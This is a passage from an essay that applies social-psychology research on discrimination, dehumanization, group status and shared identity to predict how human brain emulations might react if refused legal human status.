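| Feels that race has held them back in the past | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The 0.09 is not distinguishable from zero. The 0.26 is, but it is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the half of participants who felt most held back by race would also be in the upper half on identification, compared with 50% if there were no connection. For hostility the figure is about 64%. So if emulations resemble these participants, being refused human status might increase their hostility toward biological humans more than their identification with one another.

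Schmitt and Branscombe, who compared women with men, argue that perceived discrimination does the most harm to groups with less power, and that it is members of those groups who turn to one another to make up for it. The model would therefore apply to emulations while biological humans controlled the laws and the hardware. It would apply less well if emulations ran the economy and merely disliked what biological humans thought of them.

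### A group defined by a change to the body

African Americans grow up with their group membership, usually in families that share it, whereas an emulation would acquire hers in middle age, perhaps by choice. In *Rebels with a Cause*, Jetten, Branscombe and colleagues (2001) studied people with body piercings, who are closer to her in this respect because they joined their group by choosing to change their bodies.

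The first of their two studies measured how much discrimination participants perceived, how strongly they identified with other people with piercings, and how much they tried to set their group apart from the mainstream. Participants who perceived more discrimination identified more strongly with the group, and this accounted for their greater efforts to set it apart. In the second study, an experiment, the researchers varied how much future discrimination participants expected. Those who expected more identified more strongly with other pierced people.

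The experiment shows that expecting rejection can make people identify more with their group, at least for a short time. Similarly, Bernd Simon and colleagues found in 1998 that gay men identified more with the gay movement after being reminded that society devalued them.

Emulations differ from people with piercings in ways that could make them identify with each other more or less strongly. People with piercings can take them out before a job interview, but an emulation can't stop being an emulation, so she would have more reason to identify with others like her. On the other hand, people with piercings usually chose them partly to express a style or an attitude, and found friends who shared it. Someone who uploaded herself because she was dying of cancer would not have been looking for the company of emulations.

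The first study also suggests how rejection could lead to more rejection. Rejected emulations might emphasize whatever sets them apart, for example by giving up humanlike bodies or refusing to slow down for visitors. Ladak and colleagues found that a humanlike body does a lot to increase people's moral concern, so emulations who gave theirs up would probably lose sympathy and face more rejection.

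The source of the rejection also seems to matter. A 2022 paper listed in Exaly's *Jolanda Jetten publications by year* found that perceived discrimination made believers in conspiracy theories identify more as conspiracy theorists when it came from people in power, but not when it came from the general public. Those believers already distrusted the powerful, so the result may not carry over to emulations. If it does, a hostile ruling from a constitutional court would unite them more than years of rude remarks from the public.

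### When outsiders create the group

People can identify more with emulations only if "emulation" is an identity they can adopt. A label from outsiders isn't enough to make it one, but Tajfel and Turner wrote that, in the long run, being labelled by others can become one of the main reasons people apply a label to themselves.

African Americans, the group that Branscombe and her colleagues studied, became a people partly in this way. Slave traders and owners took people who thought of themselves as Yoruba, Igbo or Akan and treated them all as one kind of person. Their descendants became a people with its own churches, music and politics. This took generations and depended heavily on shared suffering, language and religion. An emulated nurse from Kraków and an emulated accountant from Osaka might likewise have nothing in common at first except their official classification. If that classification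 determined where they could live and whom they could sue, they would soon share many concerns.

### Which comes first

The main objection is that a strong group identity may lead people to perceive prejudice, rather than result from it. People who already care a lot about being Black, or pierced, may be quicker to notice prejudice and to blame it. An emulation who already cared a lot about being an emulation would then see insults that others missed.

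Branscombe and her colleagues tested a model in which perceiving prejudice and identifying with the group could each influence the other. The effect of identification on perceiving prejudice was 0.06, which was not significant, while the effect they had predicted, of perceiving prejudice on identification, remained significant. But they surveyed everyone only once, so the model can't really establish which came first. They also rejected another explanation, that unhappy people blame prejudice more, because its estimated effect was not significant. That estimate was −0.24, and the sample of 130 people was too small for an effect of that size to reach significance.

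Studies that follow the same people for years are better suited to the question, and they have given the model little support. *Changes in Turkish- and Resettler-origin Adolescents’ Acculturation Profiles of Identification* covers 1,016 ethnic minority students in Germany over three years. At the start, those who reported more discrimination were less likely to have a weak or middling ethnic identity. But discrimination did not predict how students' identities changed afterwards. We would see this pattern if the initial link came from something earlier in their lives, or if students with strong ethnic identities noticed more discrimination.

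*Within-Person Fluctuations in Ethnic–Racial Affect and Discrimination-Based Stress* reports less favorable results for the model. The study followed Mexican-origin adolescents for six years and compared each adolescent's responses over time. When discrimination rose, adolescents felt less positive about their ethnic group a year later and less clear about what belonging to it meant. *Perceived discrimination and contextual problems among children and adolescents in northern Chile* found no direct relation between perceived discrimination and ethnic identification in any of the groups studied.

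Rejection could plausibly weaken a group. According to *The costs of peer ethnic discrimination*, repeated exclusion may hinder a young person from developing a coherent sense of self, or make that sense less stable. If everyone treats being an emulation as shameful, some emulations will be ashamed of it.

All these participants were young, and the Chilean paper suggests that ethnic identity may have to mature before discrimination can strengthen it. It mentions a study of Latin American adults that found a connection and one of Asian American adults that didn't. Even if maturity matters, that would do little to support applying the model to emulations. A newly woken emulation would have a mature identity as a Pole and a nurse, but her identity as an emulation would be barely developed, like an adolescent's ethnic identity.

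The evidence suggests that rejection can make a group matter more to its members in the short term. Whether it builds a lasting attachment varies a great deal, and probably depends on whether the group offers its members anything besides shared rejection. Emulations with their own neighbourhoods, clubs and unions would have somewhere to go when others turned them away, while a lone emulation on a hospital ward would not and might just be unhappy.

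### Giving up on being human

These studies measured how much people cared about their minority group, but not whether they cared less about the wider one. In 2009, Inga Jasinskaja-Lahti, Karmela Liebkind and Erling Solheim addressed this with the rejection-disidentification model. They proposed that immigrants who feel discriminated against come to dislike the majority mainly because they identify less with their new country, rather than because they identify more with their ethnic group.

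Disidentification is more than weak identification. Becker and Tausch (2014) review definitions that describe it as active separation from a group, and they also include unhappiness and regret about belonging to the group. An emulation who rarely thought about being human would not have disidentified, but one who said she was glad to no longer be human would have.

If only the rejection-identification model were right, a rejected emulation might join an emulations' association and still feel human. If only the rejection-disidentification model were right, she might instead stop identifying with humanity without identifying with other emulations, and perhaps spend time only with her own copies or with nobody.

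Whether attachment to a minority group weakens attachment to the wider group seems to depend partly on government policy. *Compatibility of ethnic and national identifications under multicultural policies* uses answers that immigrants and their families gave to the European Social Survey in 2014. In countries with tolerant multicultural policies, people who felt closer to their ethnic group also tended to feel closer to the country. In countries with strict policies, they tended to feel less close to it. This was a single survey, and strict countries may differ from tolerant ones in many other ways. Still, the result suggests that an emulation's growing attachment to other emulations need not weaken its attachment to humanity.

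Immigrants are an imperfect guide because they have to acquire the identity that they later give up, whereas emulations would remember having always been human. Emulations might therefore respond to being denied human status by trying to prove that they are human. In 1968, Black sanitation workers on strike in Memphis carried signs that read "I am a man". They were acting as a group that others had treated as less than fully human, and they responded by insisting that they belonged to the wider category. Neither model rules out this kind of response, in which people identify more strongly with both the minority and humanity.

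I expect such insistence would be the commonest first reaction among emulations who had been uploaded as adults and remembered an ordinary life.

### Knowing that others see you as less than human

Emulations refused human status would also learn how biological humans see them. Psychologists use the term metadehumanization for the belief that another group sees yours as less than human. *They see us as less than human* (Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau, 2016) reports ten studies of it with 3,440 people.

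In two experiments, Americans learned that Arabs or Muslims openly regarded Americans as less than human, and became more likely to regard them as less than human in return. In a third experiment, the researchers led people to dehumanize the other group more, but this did not make them believe that the other group dehumanized them. So the influence seems to run mostly from feeling dehumanized to dehumanizing others.

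Surveys linked this to aggression. Americans who thought that Arabs dehumanized them dehumanized Arabs more, and those who did so were more supportive of measures such as torture. The same pattern appeared among Hungarians toward the Roma minority and among Israelis toward Palestinians. It held after controlling for how much people felt the other group disliked them. *Hated but still human* (Landry, Ihm and Schooler, 2020) also found that feeling dehumanized leads to more hostility than feeling disliked. If the same is true of emulations, an emulation would react with more hostility to a registrar who lists her as equipment than to a neighbour who can't stand her.

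*Ameliorating War's Shadows* describes an experiment in which about 200 people with memories of war received information suggesting that the other side saw them either as human or as less than human. The first group's average score for dehumanizing the other side was 3.30 and the second group's was 5.56, a gap of nearly 1.8 standard deviations. The information made much less difference to people with many disturbing memories. An emulation whose copies had been deleted against their will might be equally hard to reassure.

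Americans, Hungarians and Israelis are the stronger side in most of these pairs, whereas emulations would at first be the weaker side. *Backlash* (2017), by Kteily and Bruneau, is a better guide here because two of its studies surveyed Latinos and Muslims in the United States. Both groups felt heavily dehumanized. Those who felt more dehumanized were more willing to support violent over non-violent collective action and less willing to help with counterterrorism. These are correlations, and people who support violence in a questionnaire may never commit it. Still, a city that relied on emulations to report sabotage of its power grid would have reason to worry that those who felt dehumanized might be less willing to help.

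If officials dismiss an emulated person as a machine, that person could easily dismiss the officials in return as animals that need sleep and smell of food.

People also tend to overestimate how badly the other side thinks of them. Landry and colleagues (2021) report that American Democrats and Republicans each rated the other party's members about 21 points less human than their own, but believed the other side rated them about 60 points less human. Emulations might make the same mistake, especially if the biological humans they heard about most were the ones who campaigned against them.

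The obvious remedy is to tell members of the group, truthfully, that others see them as human. In the 2016 paper, Americans who learned that Muslims saw them as fully human saw Muslims as more human in turn. *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta-perceptions* (2022) reports that these Americans had read an article suggesting that Muslims in the Middle East recognised Americans' humanity, and that it also made them feel less dehumanized. *Meta-humanization reduces prejudice, even under high intergroup threat*, which reports seven studies with 1,261 people in Canada and the United Kingdom, also found benefits. It is less clear how much reassurance achieves by itself, because the experiment on war memories compared it with an insult, and the insult may have caused much of the large gap. If so, a parliament would gain more by not declaring that emulations aren't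 human than by passing a resolution saying how much it values them.

### Partial refusals and accepting relatives

Most real refusals of human status would come from some people and institutions but not others. Beata's parish might refuse her communion while the hospital, the nurses' chamber and her daughter treated her as they always had. She could then blame one cautious bishop, and the refusal would have little effect on how she saw other biological humans. If the refusal were complete, with the bank, the registrar and the landlord all giving the same reason, she could not blame it on one person.

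Private doubts would do even less damage. A biological colleague may suspect that Beata feels nothing but keep it to himself and treat her kindly. The process starts when she perceives rejection, so his opinion has no effect until she learns of it. But she might learn from an opinion poll that people have such doubts, and then wonder about everyone on the ward.

Relatives could weaken the process at a different point. Branscombe and her colleagues think people turn to their own group partly because they need to belong and the dominant group rejects them. An emulation whose biological daughter still calls for advice has less need to seek belonging among other emulations. The daughter can't restore her mother's passport, but her calls show that not all biological humans reject emulations. That makes it harder for her mother to blame humanity as a whole, rather than the interior ministry, for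 withholding the passport.

This protection depends on contact with biological humans, and the faster an emulation runs, the longer she waits between conversations with them. A very fast emulation would live through years between her daughter's Sunday calls, and during that time every friendly voice she heard would belong to an emulation or an artificial mind.

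## Leaving the group, redefining it, or competing: how low-status emulations might respond

An emulation who has friendly contact only with other emulations still lives under laws written by biological humans. If those laws rank her below biological humans, she might seek an exception for herself (individual mobility), stop caring about the ranking (social creativity), or join other emulations in trying to overturn it (social competition). Tajfel and Turner described these three responses in 1979.

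Individual mobility means leaving a group that compares badly with others, or at least keeping a distance from it. A miner's son who becomes a barrister and drops his accent improves his own position, but miners are no better off. They may be worse off, because people who expect to leave a group care less about its interests, which makes the others harder to organise.

Social creativity means changing the comparison instead of the group's position. Gérard Lemaine had groups of children compete at building huts and gave some groups worse materials. Those children tended to start building other things around the hut and to treat those as the point of the contest. A group can also keep the comparison and reverse its value, as Black Americans did with the slogan "Black is beautiful". Or it can compare itself with a group that is worse off instead of the one above it.

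Social competition means trying to beat the higher-status group at whatever the ranking is based on. Since that usually includes money, jobs and power, it leads to conflict.

Low-status groups often don't leave, redefine themselves or compete. Tajfel and Turner cite older research in which Black Americans, French Canadians and New Zealand Māori tended to look down on their own group and admire the dominant one. By the 1970s this was changing quickly, even though these groups were often less deprived than before. Tajfel and Turner concluded that inequality doesn't cause conflict until the people at the bottom stop accepting that they belong there.

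### Which response people choose

The choice depends on what people believe about the ranking: how far an individual can move from one group into another (permeability), whether the ranking is fair (legitimacy), and whether it could change (stability). A football team that finishes second in the league knows which team ranks higher, but it competes just as hard the next season because the order can change.

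Tajfel and Turner expected people to reject low status fastest when it seemed "both unstable and illegitimate" and they couldn't or wouldn't leave the group on their own. *The Importance of Status Legitimacy for Intergroup Attitudes* (Bettencourt, 2010) gives the example of Black South Africans under white rule. As more of them became educated, they probably began to question whether white prosperity was fair. Organisations such as the United Democratic Front then realised that other arrangements were possible and called for collective action.

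*Testing the basic socio-structural assumptions of social identity theory* (Scheifele, Ehrke and colleagues, 2020) derives specific predictions from the theory. The table lists these predictions and the cases they leave open.

| Can individuals leave? | Does the ranking seem fair? | Does it seem changeable? | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Individual mobility |
| No | Yes | No | Social creativity |
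| No | No | Yes | Social competition |
| No | No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | None |

The fourth row could easily describe emulations who think the law is unjust and will never change. Van Bezouw, van der Toorn and Becker (2021), in *Social creativity*, cite research showing that some people in that position accept it, while others lose hope of improving things by conventional means and become more willing to use radical ones.

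Laboratory experiments support the main predictions fairly well. Naomi Ellemers and colleagues gave people false feedback about their own ability and their group's status, and varied whether people could change groups and whether the groups' ranking could change. People who could change groups tended to aim for individual advancement. They identified less with their own group and showed signs of identifying with the higher-status one before joining it. When the ranking could change, people were ready to work together to improve their group's position, and members of low-status groups identified quite strongly with their group even before its status had improved.

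Real groups fit the predictions less well. Scheifele and colleagues surveyed 649 women in leadership positions in Spain. As predicted, those who thought men's higher status was unfair, changeable and hard for an individual woman to overcome were more willing to protest or give money for women's rights. Contrary to the prediction about individual mobility, women who thought they could never be taken as seriously as men were more likely to say that they behaved as men do to get ahead (the correlation with perceived permeability was −0.26). The results fitted the theory even less in their main study of 687 women leaders in Germany, published in 2021.

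The researchers attribute the backwards result partly to measuring individual mobility with a single question. But the result also makes sense. A woman who acts like the men in her office is still a woman, and she may act that way because she can't get ahead as one. An emulation who pretended to be biological might do so for the same reason.

### Leaving, one emulation at a time

An emulation can't become biological again, so individual mobility would mean passing as biological or persuading biological humans to treat her as one of them. Passing would be easiest by phone or in writing, unless the law required a label. In person, a sufficiently humanlike body might at least let people forget that she is an emulation. She could also argue in court that she in particular should keep her original's rights because of her memories, her daughter and her twenty years of nursing.

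Biological humans might not require an emulation who joins their group to give up her private loyalty to other emulations. In a thesis at Leiden University, Bleeker found that members of a high-status group mind when people who have joined it from a lower-status group display ties to their old group, but are less concerned about what those people feel. If the same were true here, an emulation could keep caring about other emulations as long as she ran at human speed, sat with her biological colleagues at lunch and didn't talk about her data centre.

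Even a little hope of advancement can keep people from organising. In 1990 Stephen Wright, Donald Taylor and Fathali Moghaddam placed students in a low-status group, had them take a test to join a better one, and told them all that they hadn't got in. Some students believed that the better group was open to anyone who scored high enough, some that it had a quota of 30% or 2% for people like them, and some that it had decided to take none of them. The students could accept the result, ask for another try, protest about their own case, or act with the others.

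Participants who thought the better group was open mostly accepted the result or asked for another try. Only those who thought it was completely closed favoured disruptive group protest. Even the 2% quota led people to prefer acting individually, though they were more willing to break the rules.

This gives a government that fears unrest among emulations a way to prevent it while conceding little. Suppose 10,000 emulations apply for citizenship and the government grants it to 200. The other 9,800 share a grievance, but if they behave like Wright's students, most will work on their own appeals. The 200 may not help them much either. In later experiments, people admitted under a token quota recognised that it was unjust, but they supported only those members of their old group who accepted their position or tried to advance individually by the approved route.

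Biological voters might also take the 200 as proof that the system was fair. *Reactions to tokenism* notes that observers tend to see promoting a few people from a disadvantaged group as egalitarian. In its first study, women were better than men at distinguishing token gender decisions from equal ones. So emulations would probably recognise tokenism sooner than their biological neighbours.

Tokenism might work less well on copies. *Responding to tokenism* describes a token system as one that awards status partly for merit and partly by group membership, so a rejected applicant can't be sure which one decided her case. She can tell herself that the people who got in were better qualified and that she will do better next time. But if six copies of Beata, made last week, apply for citizenship and only one gets it, the other five know that she was no better qualified. They might protest together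 at once, or, if they trust one another as much as Hanson expects, they might ask the new citizen to own the flat and sign the contracts for all six.

### Finding something else to be proud of

Emulations who saw no way to leave their group and no prospect of improving its status might decide that biological humans had been judging them by the wrong things. They could pride themselves on how fast they think, on never getting cancer, or on having saved copies that remember what they have forgotten. They could use an insult such as "machine" as a compliment. Or they could compare themselves with artificial minds, which have no childhood to remember and which several American states have barred from becoming legal persons.

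Van Bezouw and colleagues add that people can compare their present with their past. Someone who uploaded herself because she was dying has an unusually favourable comparison, since she would otherwise be dead. For the first few years, that might make almost any legal status seem acceptable. The comparison would mean less to a copy created by a company to process insurance claims.

Redefining the comparison restores pride but can leave everything else unchanged. Tajfel and Turner warn that it may also lead people to ignore how deprived they are, or to start a pointless rivalry with another deprived group. They mention the racism of poor white people, and evidence that French Canadians, after becoming more assertive, disparaged other minorities more than English Canadians did. Emulations who insisted that they were people and not mere AI might likewise become some of the strongest opponents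 of rights for artificial minds.

Pride of this kind doesn't always make people give up on what the higher-status group values. In *Social creativity strikes back*, Derks, van Laar and Ellemers (2007) argue from three experiments that valuing what a low-status group is good at can improve its members' motivation and performance at what the other group is good at. An emulated nurse who is proud of her speed might therefore work harder at the bedside manner that biological patients care about.

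This response is harder to predict because psychologists disagree about when it happens. Van Bezouw and colleagues point out that Tajfel originally thought people had to see some alternative to their low status before they would redefine it, whereas later researchers mostly say that people redefine it when they see no alternative. "Black is beautiful" seems to have been a response to a ranking that people thought was unfair, which doesn't fit the usual prediction. The Spanish survey had a similar result. The theory also doesn't predict which form the response will take, so we can't use it to work out whether emulations would boast about their speed or look down on chatbots.

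### Strikes, rights and bids for power

Collective action is what people do to improve their group's position and not only their own. In 2008 Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 results on what leads people to take it. A sense of injustice, a belief that the group can succeed, and identification with the group each had a medium-sized effect, with average correlations of 0.35, 0.34 and 0.38 respectively. With a correlation of 0.38, about 62% of people who identified more strongly than average would also be more willing than average to act. Identifying with a movement, such as feminism, had a larger effect than identifying with the category behind it, such as women.

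Van Zomeren and Maximilian Agostini published a much larger synthesis in 2021, covering more than 120,000 people, which added moral conviction as a fourth motive. Much of this research measures what people say they would do. Saying in a questionnaire that you would sign a petition carries no risk, while an emulation on strike might lose the hardware she runs on.

Emulations would easily feel wronged, at least if they expected to keep the rights their originals had. Osborne, Huo and Smith (2014) argue that in workplace disputes, the feeling that one's whole group is getting less than it deserves especially helps explain collective responses. They add that fair treatment by managers shows people that they are respected, which makes them more likely to accept decisions they dislike. A hospital that paid its emulated nurses nothing might therefore postpone a strike for years by consulting them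 about the rota.

Emulations would find it harder to believe that a strike could succeed. Suppose the hospital saved a copy of Beata on 1 March, and after four weeks of unpaid night shifts she stops work. The manager can pause her and start the copy from 1 March, who remembers none of those shifts. The copy has the same character, so if nothing changes, she will probably stop work after about four weeks too. Once the manager notices this, he can start again from the saved copy every three weeks to avoid another strike.

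This would break the strike and also prevent the nurses on the ward from building up a shared history of being badly treated, which is a large part of what makes a group. Beata's best defence might be to write herself a letter and leave it with somebody the hospital couldn't pause, such as her daughter. The next copy would recognise the style and be inclined to believe it. The right to keep their own memories might matter more to emulations than wages, because they would need it to campaign for anything else.

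People who think peaceful action is hopeless don't always stop acting. In a review of protest research, Becker and Tausch observe that psychologists have mostly studied moderate protests such as peaceful demonstrations. They propose that people who support sabotage or violence are moved by different judgments and emotions. In three studies of German students, Indian Muslims and British Muslims, Becker, Tausch and their colleagues linked anger to moderate protest and contempt to extreme action. Angry people usually still want something from the other side, but an emulation who had come to despise biological humans might not think them worth persuading.

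Jiménez-Moya, Rodríguez-Bailón and colleagues report that people who identify strongly with a disadvantaged group contest its position through collective action even when the group itself describes that position as fair and deserved. So a clan that taught its members to be content with deletion might still produce a few rebels, and they would be the members who cared most about the clan.

Biological humans would not all react to such protests in the same way. *Qualified support for normative vs. non-normative protest* reports four experiments with 1,092 people on how members of advantaged groups see protest by disadvantaged ones. Members less invested in their own group were most supportive of peaceful protest where progress was possible and of disruptive protest where it wasn't. If this pattern held, biological humans who didn't much care about being biological might forgive emulations for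 disrupting a data centre in a country that had closed its courts to them, but not in one that was about to give them the vote.

A strike or a lawsuit usually asks for equal treatment, but social competition can also aim to put the lower group on top. In *Support for Group-Based Inequality Among Members of Low-Status Groups*, Carvalho, Pinto and colleagues put 113 people into minimal groups of high or low status and led all of them to see the ranking as unstable. Low-status participants who identified more with their group tended to support inequality between groups more, which in turn went with more willingness to act collectively. The researchers argue that people who expect to overtake the group above them have a reason to defend the hierarchy.

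That was one small experiment with groups that meant nothing to their members. But if the same thing happened with emulations, we would need to know whether campaigners wanted equality or higher status than biological humans, and we might not be able to tell from their slogans. Their response to guarantees for biological humans, such as protected pensions or reserved seats in parliament, would be better evidence, because a movement that only wanted equality would have little reason to object.

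### A boundary that opens one way

Biological humans can become emulations, but the reverse would be difficult. Most research on permeability is about whether people at the bottom can move up. *Status Protection in High Status Minority-Groups* (Ellemers, 1992), an experiment with 129 high school students, also considered people who risked losing their place in a group. Those students wanted to keep their place, whereas a healthy person might pay to upload, and so join the lower-status group, in order to live longer.

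Because emulations can't leave their group, social identity theory predicts that they will redefine it if they accept their low status and compete with biological humans if they don't. The prediction for biological humans is less clear, because the theory barely covers dominant groups whose members expect to join the lower-status group.

Old age may be the nearest comparison, since people can enter that group but not leave it to become young again. Many countries pay for generous pensions, partly because voters expect to need them. Biological humans who planned to upload would have the same reason to want good laws for emulations. This would work only if uploading were cheap enough for most people to expect to do it. If a scan cost ten million dollars, most voters would never become emulations, and they might resent the few who could.

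The comparison with aging also fails when the scan doesn't destroy the brain. A person who ages is no longer young, but the person scanned is still biological afterwards, and her copy wakes up with fewer rights. She could have voted against emulations' rights the day before because she failed to imagine that she might wake up as the copy, and the copy would remember casting that vote.

Having chosen to upload could also make an emulation's lower status seem fairer. Biological humans might tell her that she knew the law when she signed the consent form, much as people tell migrants who complain about their visas. She might agree, and the theory predicts that she would then be less inclined to protest. But that argument doesn't apply to a copy whom somebody else decided to make, or to an emulation who uploaded herself before the law changed.

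New arrivals would also keep changing the group. Unlike people born into a low-status group, they would remember being full citizens, which could keep the others from accepting low status. Some would bring useful skills, such as a retired judge who knows how to bring a case. Newcomers might also identify more with biological humans than earlier emulations did, and regard those emulations as extremists.

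### Low in law and high in skill

An emulated surgeon who had practised for two hundred subjective years might be the best surgeon in the country but still be unable to own a car. Tajfel and Turner's account of when conflict breaks out assumes an "ideal case" in which the groups' status roughly matches their share of money and power. They point out that status is only the result of a comparison, so a group can rank high on one measure and low on another, but they don't say what happens when the rankings differ this much.

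Social identity theory suggests that skilled and prosperous emulations would be more likely to rebel than miserable ones. If biological humans justified their higher legal status by saying that emulations were mere tools, the justification would become less convincing each time an emulated surgeon outperformed her biological colleagues. Emulations would come to see the ranking as unfair, and as changeable too if their wealth were growing. Because they could not become biological, they would then meet all the theory's conditions for social competition. This prediction fits the observation that the minorities of the 1960s and 1970s became assertive as they became less deprived.

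Wealth could also weaken the group. A rich emulation could hire lawyers, buy a humanlike body and live somewhere that treated her well. If enough rich emulations did that, the group would lose the members who could afford to lead it, and the poorer ones might be left with a strong grievance and little hope.

Biological humans would also react, perhaps badly. Tajfel and Turner expect a dominant group that believes in its own superiority to discriminate intensely when a lower-status group tries to change the ranking. After the American Civil War, they write, white Southerners quickly replaced their image of Black people as childlike with an openly hostile one. People who were fond of their emulated assistants might similarly change their minds when the assistants began buying houses next door. Humans who privately thought the ranking was unjust are harder to predict. Tajfel and Turner cite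 evidence suggesting that such people may discriminate more while their position is secure and less once it is unstable.

An emulation's speed would also affect how changeable the ranking looked to her. Suppose a government promises to give emulations the vote in four years. An emulation running at human speed might well wait for it, but for one running at a thousand times human speed the wait would be 4,000 years, longer than any legal system has lasted. Both might think the present law unjust, but only the slower one would have much reason to expect it to change in any period she could plan for, so she would be likelier to join a lawful campaign. The faster one would be in the fourth row of the table, where the theory makes no prediction and people sometimes turn to sabotage. If Hanson is right that faster emulations would have higher status, the ones most tempted to give up on lawful reform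 would also be among the most capable.

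## Keeping emulations and biological humans within one human identity

An emulation who has given up on changing the law may still think of herself as human, an identity she shares with the people who wrote it. Governments that feared conflict between emulations and biological humans might therefore try to make being human matter more to both groups.

The idea comes from the common ingroup identity model, which the American psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio began developing in the 1980s. They argue that people who come to see outsiders as members of a larger shared group will extend to them the loyalty they feel towards their own group. Dovidio, Gaertner and Shnabel list four ways of seeing people from two groups: as one group, as two subgroups within one group, as two groups, or as separate individuals.

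Recategorization means coming to see two groups as one. Someone who sees two subgroups within one group has a dual identity, as Beata would if she thought of herself as an emulated human. Leaders can encourage either view by reminding people of a group they already share, such as a nation or company, or by giving them a common goal.

### The winter survival experiment

In *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989) tested this with 360 students at the University of Delaware. Each session began with two groups of three students in separate rooms. The students imagined that their plane had crashed in the woods of northern Minnesota in January, and ranked ten items from the wreck, such as a gun and a can of shortening, by how useful they would be for survival. Each trio chose a name for itself and agreed on one ranking.

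The researchers then brought the trios together in one of three ways. Some sat in alternating seats around a single table, chose a new name for all six and agreed on a joint ranking, hoping to beat another group of six. Others sat on opposite sides of the table, kept their old names and competed trio against trio. The rest sat at separate tables with their backs to one another, chose nicknames and competed as individuals. In every case the winners qualified for a $10 lottery.

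Afterwards the students rated one another from 1 to 7 on how likeable, honest, cooperative and valuable they had been. They also said whom they would choose as leader if the crash were real.

| How the researchers treated the six students | Average rating of own trio | Average rating of other trio | Gap | Chose a leader from own trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 | 44% |
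| Two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 | 62% |
| Separate individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 | 65% |

The gap was largest when the trios stayed separate. Students in the one-group sessions closed most of it by thinking better of the other trio, while their opinion of their own trio hardly changed. Students treated as individuals closed some of it by thinking less of everybody, especially their former teammates.

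The votes for leader gave less support for treating students as individuals. Half of the six candidates came from a student's own trio, so 50% would suggest no bias. About a quarter of the students treated as individuals voted for themselves. With these self-votes excluded, the rest still chose former teammates about as often as students in the two-group sessions did.

A hospital with emulated and biological nurses might reduce favouritism by ignoring substrate and judging each nurse individually, which many people would consider fair. But this might also leave the nurses less fond of one another. Giving them a shared name and a shared task might do more to help them get on.

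The three arrangements differed in many ways. The one-group students, for example, had already heard that they had won, which may have put them in a generous mood. In an earlier experiment by Gaertner and Dovidio, the two groups always cooperated and only the seating varied. Students in alternating seats still felt more like one group and showed less bias in choosing a leader.

Seeing others as part of one's own group may also help people work together. Otten describes two studies in which people built an object from instructions and did better when they thought the instructions came from their own minimal group. The difference shrank when the researchers introduced a category that included both groups. If this carries over to emulations, a biological nurse might follow an emulated surgeon's instructions more accurately when she thinks of herself and the surgeon as surgical staff.

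### Keeping the smaller group as well

The students in Delaware had belonged to their trios for only a few minutes, so they had little to give up. An emulation who had spent years campaigning with other emulations might resent being told that the difference doesn't matter. *Superordinate identities and intergroup conflict* (Wenzel, Mummendey and Waldzus, 2007) points out that people may see such efforts as an attempt to take away their identity and respond by insisting on it more strongly.

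*Subgroup Relations* (Hornsey and Hogg, 2000) studied humanities students and maths and science students at the same university. It varied whether a task drew attention to their field of study, to their being university students, or to both. Students were most biased when the task emphasised only the university, and least biased when it emphasised both.

A dual identity may also help goodwill spread from one emulation to others. If Beata's colleagues grow fond of her but forget that she is an emulation, they may be no fonder of other emulations. Manfredi, Puzella and colleagues, in *AI-driven digital humans for E-contact*, cite a 2003 experiment by Roberto González and Rupert Brown. People who thought well of the outsiders they had met were more likely to think well of other outsiders when both the smaller groups and the wider one were prominent.

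But dual identities don't always help. In a multicultural American high school, Gaertner and colleagues found that students who saw the school's ethnic groups as "different groups playing on the same team" were less biased. In a study of a bank merger, a dual identity was associated with more bias. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that the wider group explains the difference. Ethnic groups extend far beyond one school, so nobody judges them by how typical they are of it. Two merging banks are wholly inside the new bank, and each may want it to be run its way.

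Humanity is more like the merged bank, because it would include all emulations and all biological humans. The two groups could therefore argue over what a proper human is like. Members of a team argue less over what a proper member is like if they accept that the team needs different kinds of player and that no single position can represent the whole team.

Majorities and minorities also tend to want different things from a shared identity. Bilewicz and Bilewicz (2012), in *Who defines humanity?*, describe a study of two Jewish groups in Israel, the higher-status Ashkenazim and the lower-status Mizrahim. Mizrahim who identified strongly with their group preferred to talk about differences when they planned to meet the other group. The paper's explanation is that people who want to change who has power need a strong group to do it with. An unpaid emulated nurse might also prefer to talk about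 differences, because pay would be one of them.

The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam takes the opposite view. In *Omniculturalism as Transformational Wisdom* (2026), he argues that celebrating group differences has caused conflict and held minorities back, and that societies should build on what people have in common. But in his earlier survey with James Breckenridge, Black and Hispanic Americans preferred multiculturalism. Emulations might prefer it too once they had a culture of their own to protect. A newly woken emulation, whose culture is still that of the person she was copied from, might prefer Moghaddam's approach.

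### When "we are all human" becomes an excuse

Some people already care about people everywhere and count them as part of their own group, which the psychologist Sam McFarland calls identification with all humanity. He found that people who score high on it are less ethnocentric and support human rights more. Bilewicz and Bilewicz object that it is easy to claim to love humanity in a questionnaire, and that as of 2012 nobody had measured how such people behaved towards actual outsiders.

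Thinking of others as fellow humans can also have unwelcome effects, because people sometimes explain bad behaviour as human. In *What does it mean to be human?*, Morton and Postmes (2011) asked 83 British participants to think about British soldiers torturing Iraqi prisoners. They varied whether participants thought in terms of humanity or the two sides, and whether they had a kind or cruel image of human nature. Those who thought in terms of humanity and saw it as cruel felt less guilty and justified the torture more.

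A second experiment, with 86 people, was about terrorism against Britain. Participants with the same dark view of humanity were more understanding of the terrorists, but also more supportive of countries using extreme force to defend themselves. If everyone is naturally violent, both an attack and a brutal response to it are easier to understand.

People may appeal to shared humanity to excuse their group when they feel accused. Morton and Postmes (2011), in *Moral duty or moral defence?*, found that members of a group that had done harm felt less guilt and expected more forgiveness if they saw the victims as fellow humans. This happened only when their own group's morality was in doubt. The studies had 58 and 52 participants, so the effect may be less reliable than it looks.

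*Awareness of Common Humanity Reduces Empathy and Heightens Expectations of Forgiveness* (Greenaway, Louis and Wohl, 2012) reports three small experiments in which participants thought about people their own group had harmed. Thinking of the victims as fellow humans made participants expect more forgiveness, especially when the wrong seemed long ago. Those who expected forgiveness felt less remorse.

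Differences in speed would complicate this. If an emulation running at a thousand times human speed injured a biological human, she would live through more than eighty years in the following month. She might expect forgiveness while the person she injured was still in hospital.

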